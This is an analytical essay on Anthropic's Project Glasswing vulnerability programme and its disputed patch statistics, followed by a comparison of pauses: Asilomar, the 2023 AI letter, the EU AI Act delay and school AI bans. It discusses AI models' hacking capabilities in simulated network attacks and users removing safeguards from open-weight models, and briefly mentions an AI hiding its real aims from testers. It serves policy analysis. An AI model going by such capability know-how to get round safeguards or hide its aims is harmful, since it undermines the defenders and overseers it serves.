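By May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or 14%. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), published about six weeks after the launch, gave three reasons for the low number. Most of the 90 days that maintainers normally get had not yet passed. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably missed some fixes in its count. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

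The November figures can be used to test the claim that it was too early to judge, because by then the 90 days had run out for every flaw reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 early reports, they would cover only 39% of them. Anthropic has since found that many of its reports duplicated each other. If duplicates were as common among the early reports as in the whole ledger, about 23%, the share rises to roughly half. Some of the patches were for later reports, so the true share is lower unless maintainers made many fixes that Anthropic missed.

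Project Zero's 85% within 90 days is far higher, but the two programmes create very different amounts of work. Project Zero sent 376 reports under its deadline in three years, about two-thirds of them to Microsoft, Apple and Google, which pay people to fix flaws. Anthropic sent 5,087 in roughly seven months, many to volunteers. At Project Zero's pace, that would have taken about forty years. According to the May update, maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, though that average presumably covers only the flaws already patched.

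### The dispute over the numbers

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, is the programme's most persistent critic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 37,966 candidates with 217 fixes and calls the result "a staggering failure". Garrity's table shows that between early September and early November the ledger gained nearly 12,000 candidates and only 15 fixes, while duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. He had warned that duplicates would increase, because the longer a flaw waits in a queue, the more likely someone else is to find it.

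A success rate should compare patches with reports, because a maintainer can't fix a flaw without hearing about it. Patches amount to 12% of reports but only 0.6% of candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected flaw that the model produced, before anyone had checked it. The lower figure still matters, because an unchecked candidate protects nobody, but it reflects a shortage of people to check and report flaws as much as any failure to fix them.

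The number of fixes is also in dispute. While the ledger gained 15 fixes, Anthropic's dashboard gained 208, from 421 to 629. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already pointed out the mismatch in September and suspected careless record-keeping. The ledger may lag because Anthropic updates it rarely and in bulk, and reveals which project a flaw belongs to only when the flaw's disclosure period ends. Garrity's search of public records found 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. The dashboard suggests that fixes did not stall, but outsiders cannot check most of the 629 until Anthropic publishes the details.

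The quality of the findings is harder to defend. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the checked candidates were real, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers will probably not fix, for instance because the affected code is hard to reach. Of the ledger entries that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. Maintainers have limited time, so an exaggerated rating can delay the repair of a worse flaw.

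In October Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, which sends unchecked findings to maintainers who sign up. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that professional testers reviewed 97 findings the scanner had rated serious. They judged that 85 were good enough to report, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was wrong. An engineer at OpenSSL, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, said the reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

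Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had a worse experience. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Stenberg reviewed 34 reports and found that 19 did not describe security flaws and six described minor ones. The other nine were still undecided. The samples differ, since the testers assessed only findings rated serious, across 48 projects, while curl is a single project that many people have already searched for flaws. But maintainers also know what their software is meant to protect against, which outside testers may not. The scanner moves the work of checking from Anthropic's contractors to the maintainers. It also sets no compulsory 90-day deadline for unchecked findings, which spares volunteers but gives up the pressure that Project Zero considers essential.

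Neither count includes what the partners fixed in their own products. Anthropic says they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than the ledger showed for the entire open-source effort in November. Anthropic quotes Microsoft, another partner, as expecting its number of new patches to "continue trending larger for some time". A fair assessment of Glasswing would include these fixes, though the partners have not said how many resulted from using Mythos Preview.

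Business customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks without the withheld model, using the less capable public model Claude Opus 4.7. That is more than three times the number of open-source patches on the dashboard after seven months. The customers were repairing their own code and did not have to persuade a volunteer to do it, so the comparison suggests that the speed of repair depends more on who owns the code than on which model found the flaw.

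Both sides have a stake in the argument. VulnCheck sells its own information about dangerous flaws, and Anthropic benefits if people believe its model is powerful and carefully managed. Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared.

### Seven months, or five weeks

How long the head start lasted depends on whose access ends it.

| 2026 | Who gained the capability |
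|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations, through Project Glasswing |
| Mid-May | OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 matches the first Mythos version in a British government test |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries |
| 21 August | Customers of Claude Security, who get the results of Mythos 5 scans but not the model |
| 6 October | Security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access |
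| November | Anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model |

The British test came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that measures what models can do. AISI simulates a company's network and counts how often a model completes a 32-step attack on it without help. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview each succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, while a newer version of Mythos succeeded in 6. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) adds that the newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulated attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to be confident that the difference between 3 and 6 successes is real, but Anthropic probably regained a small lead.

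Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* concludes from the same institute's work that advanced hacking ability was spreading among the leading models. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reports that sceptics made the same point using a range of other tests. If the head start ended with a rival's model, it lasted about five weeks. But OpenAI also controls how people use its models, so attackers would have had to get past its safeguards.

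An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, marks a clearer end to the defenders' head start because users can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot take it back. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put these models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. NIST, the American standards agency, then tested the open-weight Kimi K3 on the 32-step attack. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5.

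Its successor matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three newly built simulations, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, released the model in October and published its weights in November. The lag was therefore about five months from the release of Mythos 5 and about seven from the announcement of Mythos Preview. In June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

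OpenAI and Moonshot AI were building their own systems, so part of the seven-month gap would have existed even if Anthropic had not withheld Mythos Preview. Anthropic could control only whether attackers could use Mythos Preview itself in April. Withholding it gave defenders a head start of somewhere between five weeks and seven months, depending on how well the safeguards on GPT-5.5 and its successors held.

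The launch partners alone found thousands of flaws during the head start, but defenders had not finished checking and patching when the open-weight model arrived. By then, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws reported to them, and more than 31,000 candidates had not gone through an outside check. A patch also protects users only once they install it, as Anthropic notes about its own count and Willis notes about Project Zero's.

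Money for the repairs also came late. TNW (2026) reports that Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security on 21 August, more than four months into the programme. The fund will pay for patching widely used projects and for automating the work. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic began using Mythos 5 for Claude Security's scans on the same day. This gave defenders the model's findings without giving attackers the model, which is a way to extend a head start to more defenders after the first group.

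### Did attackers exploit more flaws?

A head start should reduce attacks, so the most important figure is how many flaws attackers exploit. Researchers record newly found flaws in a public catalogue called CVE, and VulnCheck lists those that attackers have exploited. Garrity counted 93,450 new CVE entries in 2026 by early November, nearly twice the roughly 48,000 recorded in all of 2025. This count doesn't show whether attackers exploited a larger share of flaws than before.

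Even if attackers exploited the same 1% of the flaws recorded in each year, for example, the number exploited would rise from about 480 for 2025 to more than 900 for 2026. An early count for 2026 would also be too low, because attackers would have had less time to exploit newly recorded flaws.

The share of recorded flaws that are exploited is a poor harm rate because it divides by the number of flaws found, not by exposure to attack. When defenders search harder, they record more flaws, many of them minor, so the share falls even if attackers attack as often as before. Attacks per organisation, or per device running a given program, would be closer to deaths per mile.

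Garrity found that attackers had exploited 2 of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, or 0.45%. He takes this as evidence that the flaws are of little use to attackers and that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But a successful head start would produce the same result, because maintainers would have patched the flaws before attackers found them. The low rate could also be due to chance. If attackers exploited 1% of all flaws, they would exploit four or five out of 442 on average, and two or fewer nearly one time in five. Many of the flaws became public only recently, and the figure covers only those with a public catalogue entry, not the thousands that Anthropic has yet to publish.

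Anthropic's reporting schedule could provide a better test. Anthropic had reported flaws to 281 open-source projects by 22 May and to 680 by 2 November, so some projects had months longer to prepare than others. If researchers knew which projects were in each group, they could compare how often attackers broke into software from each. Anthropic probably scanned the most important projects early, and attackers prefer those too, so the study would have to compare projects of similar size and use. The study would also have to follow them well into 2027, because a model with this ability has been free to download only since November.

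## Pauses and postponements: recombinant DNA, the 2023 AI letter, EU rules and schools

Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start that ended when rivals built similar models. Whoever calls a pause can instead say in advance what the time is for and what will end it, so that others can check whether the work got done. The table compares three pauses on those points, with two rows for the European Union because the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed one kind of ending and the lawmakers chose another.

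| Pause | What it held back | What the time was for | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two types of gene-splicing experiment | Studying the hazards, finding ways to contain them, holding an international meeting | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment |
| AI open letter, 2023 (never followed) | Training of systems stronger than GPT-4 | Writing shared safety rules that outsiders would audit | At least six months |
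| EU high-risk AI rules, as proposed in 2025 | The start of the rules | Finishing technical standards | A decision that the standards were ready, or a final date |
| EU high-risk AI rules, as passed in 2026 | The start of the rules | Finishing technical standards | Fixed dates in 2027 and 2028 |

### Recombinant DNA: seven months, then rules

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, joined DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals to DNA from bacteria. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, worried that such molecules could get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and endanger laboratory workers. Berg put off further experiments. The next year other researchers described a much easier way to join DNA from any two organisms, so many laboratories could now do what only Berg's had done.

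In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), a letter to *Science*, Berg, David Baltimore and nine other scientists asked researchers worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as the small rings found in bacteria. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading.

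The letter did not define "better" or "adequate", but its signers did ask the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards, develop ways to limit them and write guidelines. They also asked for an international meeting early in 1975. NIH set up the committee in October 1974, and about 150 scientists met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California.

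Scientists everywhere complied with the pause, according to Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Compliance was probably easier than it would be in most industries, because the field was small, NIH paid for most of the work and the pause lasted only seven months.

After the meeting, the organisers admitted that the hazards were still extremely difficult to evaluate (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*). The scientists had therefore not met the letter's first condition, and they relied on the second. They agreed that most work could resume if the precautions, set at four levels, matched the estimated risk. Researchers at the lowest level wore laboratory coats and did not eat in the laboratory,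 while those at the highest worked behind air locks and showered on the way out. The scientists also planned to use weakened bacteria that could not survive in nature, though these were still in development.

Some experiments stayed off limits, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous germs. James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter, voted against the organisers' statement.

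NIH turned the Asilomar scheme into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Some experiments required a strain of *E. coli* altered so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines bound only NIH-funded researchers, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies followed them voluntarily. Members of Congress proposed several laws, including a total moratorium, but none passed. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists the ways NIH then loosened its rules.

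| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Less strict guidelines, with a procedure for amending them |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for other experiments, and fewer notices to NIH |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Further revision, still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding |

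By 1981 Baltimore was proposing to make the guidelines voluntary. The committee voted 17 to 3 for the compulsory version instead.

The guidelines had no amendment procedure for more than two years after they were first issued. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the committee, thinks this may have been a bigger problem than the strictness of the original rules. He writes in the foreword to the memoir of Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, that without such a procedure, a proposal to change the guidelines could look like an attempt to violate them.

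### Why the benefit is hard to show

The pause produced a standing committee, a scale of precautions and, later, weakened bacteria. It also improved ordinary laboratory safety, because many people who took up gene-splicing came from other fields and had to learn to handle microbes under the new rules. Grace reports that Berg and the Harvard geneticist George Church consider this one of Asilomar's most important results. Walters estimates that the whole episode, including the guidelines, delayed research by two or three years at most.

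Nobody can show that the recombinant DNA pause prevented an outbreak. The dangers that worried the scientists turned out to be almost non-existent, so there would probably have been no victims without it. Everyone also stopped at the same time, which left no comparison group. The harmless outcome does not mean the pause was a mistake. If there had been a one-in-ten chance of a deadly epidemic, waiting seven months would have been sensible, even though nine times in ten it would have looked unnecessary afterwards. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known that the risk was small.

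Grace also considers what the precautions would have achieved if the danger had been real. Suppose an organism escaped from a laboratory about once a month and the precautions halved the rate. If it caused stomach aches, there would be half as many outbreaks, but if a single escape could destroy civilisation, the precautions would only delay the disaster by about a month.

The rules also made it harder to learn whether they were needed. Fredrickson writes that they "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". NIH researchers wanted to put DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, into *E. coli* and see whether mice became infected, but they needed a laboratory with the highest level of containment. They reported in 1979 that the virus's DNA in *E. coli* was far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH proposed a broader programme of risk research only in April 1979, nearly five years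 after scientists had called for one in their letter.

Better evidence may still be available. Grace suggests finding out how often harmless laboratory organisms escaped in the years after Asilomar. If the number of escapes per experiment fell as the guidelines spread, the same precautions probably also reduced escapes of dangerous organisms.

### Six months without a pause

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Thousands of people signed it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Elon Musk. They asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to spend the time writing shared safety protocols that independent experts would audit. They wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories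 did not stop quickly.

No major laboratory agreed. This is some of what companies and governments did by 22 September.

| 2023 | Companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| March–April | Google merges its two main AI laboratories; OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says it is not yet training GPT-5 | Italy blocks ChatGPT for about a month; Britain promises £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI |
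| May–June | Google releases PaLM 2 and says it is training a successor, Gemini | The European Parliament votes to add rules for the models behind chatbots to the AI Act |
| July | Anthropic releases Claude 2, Meta releases Llama 2 and Musk launches an AI company, xAI; four companies found a joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum | The White House obtains voluntary safety promises from seven companies |
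| August–September | Anthropic publishes a policy that ties its safety measures to what its models can do | China's rules for public AI services take effect; eight more companies make the White House's promises |

If Google had obeyed the letter, Gemini would probably have come later, although none of the models released in those months clearly outperformed GPT-4. Many people thought at the time that a pause would have nothing to stop. *Pause For Thought*, an essay the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that autumn, reports a common view that companies would need more than six months of preparation before training their next big models anyway. But Google was already training Gemini, and in December it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests.

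The table gives less evidence about whether people would have used the time well. Governments and companies began preparing without a pause, but the letter had itself drawn attention to the subject, so these months do not show what would have happened without the campaign. By the end of the six months there were voluntary promises and one company's own policy, but no shared protocols under independent audit, which were the letter's main aim. At that pace, a six-month pause would have ended with the protocols unfinished. Engineers with no large model to train might have written them faster, but their employers might equally have had the engineers prepare for the end of the pause.

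### Simple, surgical and regulatory pauses

In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted a debate on pausing AI. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, and many had signed the letter, but the organisers could not find anyone to defend its proposal as written. Alexander calls that proposal a "simple pause" and describes two main objections to it.

One objection to a pause is the "compute overhang". A pause might slow the discovery of better training methods a little, but chips would keep getting cheaper, so AI could leap forward when the pause ended instead of improving gradually. The price of computing has historically halved every two to three years. If it halves every two and a half years, a dollar buys 15% more computing after six months and 16 times as much after ten years. The overhang is therefore a weak objection to a six-month pause but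 a strong one to a long pause, though companies could also use a short pause to stockpile chips.

The other objection is that if only the most careful companies or countries pause, the others catch up, and the careful ones lose influence over how the technology develops.

A "surgical pause" is meant to answer both objections through timing. Safety researchers learn more when they have advanced models to study, so the leading developers would keep going until just before AI became dangerous, then stop for slightly less time than their rivals needed to catch up. But nobody may know when that moment has come or how long the lead is. Leads may also be short, since freely downloadable models are only a few months behind closed ones at hacking.

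David Manheim, one of the debaters, proposed something closer to a pause that ends when a condition is met. Governments would stop the training of the most powerful models until they had set up an agency to check new models for dangerous abilities, similar to the US agency that approves medicines. Alexander expects such an agency to be overcautious but thinks this may be acceptable if the alternative is catastrophe. One example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Alexander writes that under it, the United States has had no major nuclear accident since 1975 but also built no plants until 2023. But a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, and dozens of reactors that companies had already planned or begun opened after 1975, although the country did almost stop starting new ones.

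The American pause in funding some virus research is a better precedent for tying a pause to a rule. In October 2014 the government stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza and two related coronaviruses more dangerous, until it had a policy for reviewing them. It adopted one and resumed funding in December 2017. Meeting the condition ended the pause, although it took three years, and adopting a policy does not show that the research became safer.

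### A pause with no natural end

Matthew Barnett, another debater, argued that a pause could easily last longer than its supporters intended. Governments stopped testing nuclear weapons above ground in 1958, later resumed, and then banned such tests permanently by treaty in 1963. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany put a three-month hold on a plan to keep its nuclear plants running longer. It never revived the plan, and the last plants closed in 2023.

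An exit test prevents this only if someone can meet it. Suppose a government would lift a pause on AI once developers had proved that a new system did not hide its real aims. If nobody knows how to prove this, the pause is permanent in practice. A test can also be too easy, such as a rule that ends a pause as soon as an agency exists, whether or not the agency can detect anything. A government could avoid both faults by requiring, for example, that inspectors find at least nine in ten of the dangerous abilities that testers had hidden in a model. However, officials would have to choose the figure before they knew how hard it was to reach.

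Some campaigners for stopping AI reply that the question of when to restart can wait, since people put out a kitchen fire before they decide when to cook again. That reasoning works when everyone can see the danger. But people disagree about whether AI poses one, and they would bring the same disagreement to the decision on when to restart. Nora Belrose, who opposed any pause, predicted that lifting it would become a "highly politicized culture war issue" with little connection to safety research.

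Belrose also argued that under a pause, the researchers who cared least about safety would move to countries without one, illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad, and safety research would need official approval. Manheim answered that treaties often do some good without working perfectly, and cited the bans on human cloning and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manheim accepted Barnett's point that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but doubted that governments would keep a policy that everyone agreed had become irrelevant.

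Delay would also postpone the benefits, and Alexander thinks the loss could be enormous. Alexander estimates about a 20% chance that AI destroys the world, and an over 50% chance that humanity without AI is dead or in steep decline within a century, largely because of engineered diseases. Alexander therefore prefers short, well-timed pauses to a long stop. These estimates are one person's guesses, and different guesses could reverse the conclusion.

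Manheim concluded that the two sides differed mostly in their predictions, not their values. Opponents of a pause expected AI systems to turn out safe by default, while Manheim judged that most supporters were open to evidence that a particular system was safe. If so, both sides should be able to agree on at least some exit tests, because they would expect different results from the same test.

### The EU postpones its own rules

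The EU's delay holds back the rules while companies go on selling and using the technology, which reverses the usual order. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI cover uses such as marking exams, sorting job applications and scoring people for credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws.

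The official reason for the delay was that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed. The AI Act sets out requirements such as accuracy and human oversight in general terms. European standards bodies turn these into specific steps by writing harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the law presumes that companies following those standards comply. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline, and then a second one in August 2025.

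In November 2025 the Commission proposed an exit test. Most high-risk rules would start six months after it confirmed that the standards and other aids were available, and the rules for products twelve months after. Without confirmation, they would start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected the condition and kept only the dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amended law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026)). It delays most high-risk rules by 16 months and those for products by 12.

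Lawmakers gave up less than it may appear. The Commission's version would have started the rules at whichever point came first, so the test could only have shortened the delay. For the rules to start before the fixed date of 2 December 2027, the Commission would have had to confirm the standards before 2 June 2027. Fixed dates let companies plan, but the rules then start on the same day even if the standards are finished early or not at all.

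So far there is little sign of an early finish. The European Parliament reports that one harmonised standard, on quality management for providers of AI systems, appeared in October 2026 and that the rest were still in development. If the Commission was right that companies need six months with the standards before the rules begin, the others have to be ready by June 2027 for the postponement to serve its purpose, and anyone can check then whether they are.

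Raposo (2026), a legal scholar, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU "only bought (itself) more time". Raposo thinks the AI Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that postponing it changes neither. But the missing standards were a real obstacle, and even a simpler law would need some of them.

Some effects of the delay will outlast it, because a system already on the market when the rules start generally does not have to comply until its maker significantly changes the design. A company could sell a recruitment program in November 2027 and leave it outside the rules for years. The EU can act faster where no standard is needed. The same amending law banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, and that ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

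### Student use of AI in two American cities

The two largest school districts in the United States restricted generative AI in September 2026. New York City banned its use by elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* It is unclear whether either district has said what would end its restriction or how it will measure the effects. This matters more in Los Angeles, because a moratorium is by definition temporary.

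Existing research does not offer a ready-made test for when schools should end a pause on AI. A Stanford University review, which Education Week covered in November, found 1,686 papers on AI in schools, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. A sensible condition for ending a pause would therefore apply to one kind of tool at a time. For example, a district could allow a tutoring program once pupils who used it in a trial did better than similar pupils on a test taken without AI.

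The districts could run such a trial themselves by letting randomly chosen schools lift the restriction a year before the rest. New York's exemption for high schools is a poorer comparison, since pupils change schools, teachers and subjects when they start high school. Students can ask a chatbot for an essay as easily at home as in class, so any evaluation would also have to count home use. English pupils seem to have made up at home the phone time they lost at school.
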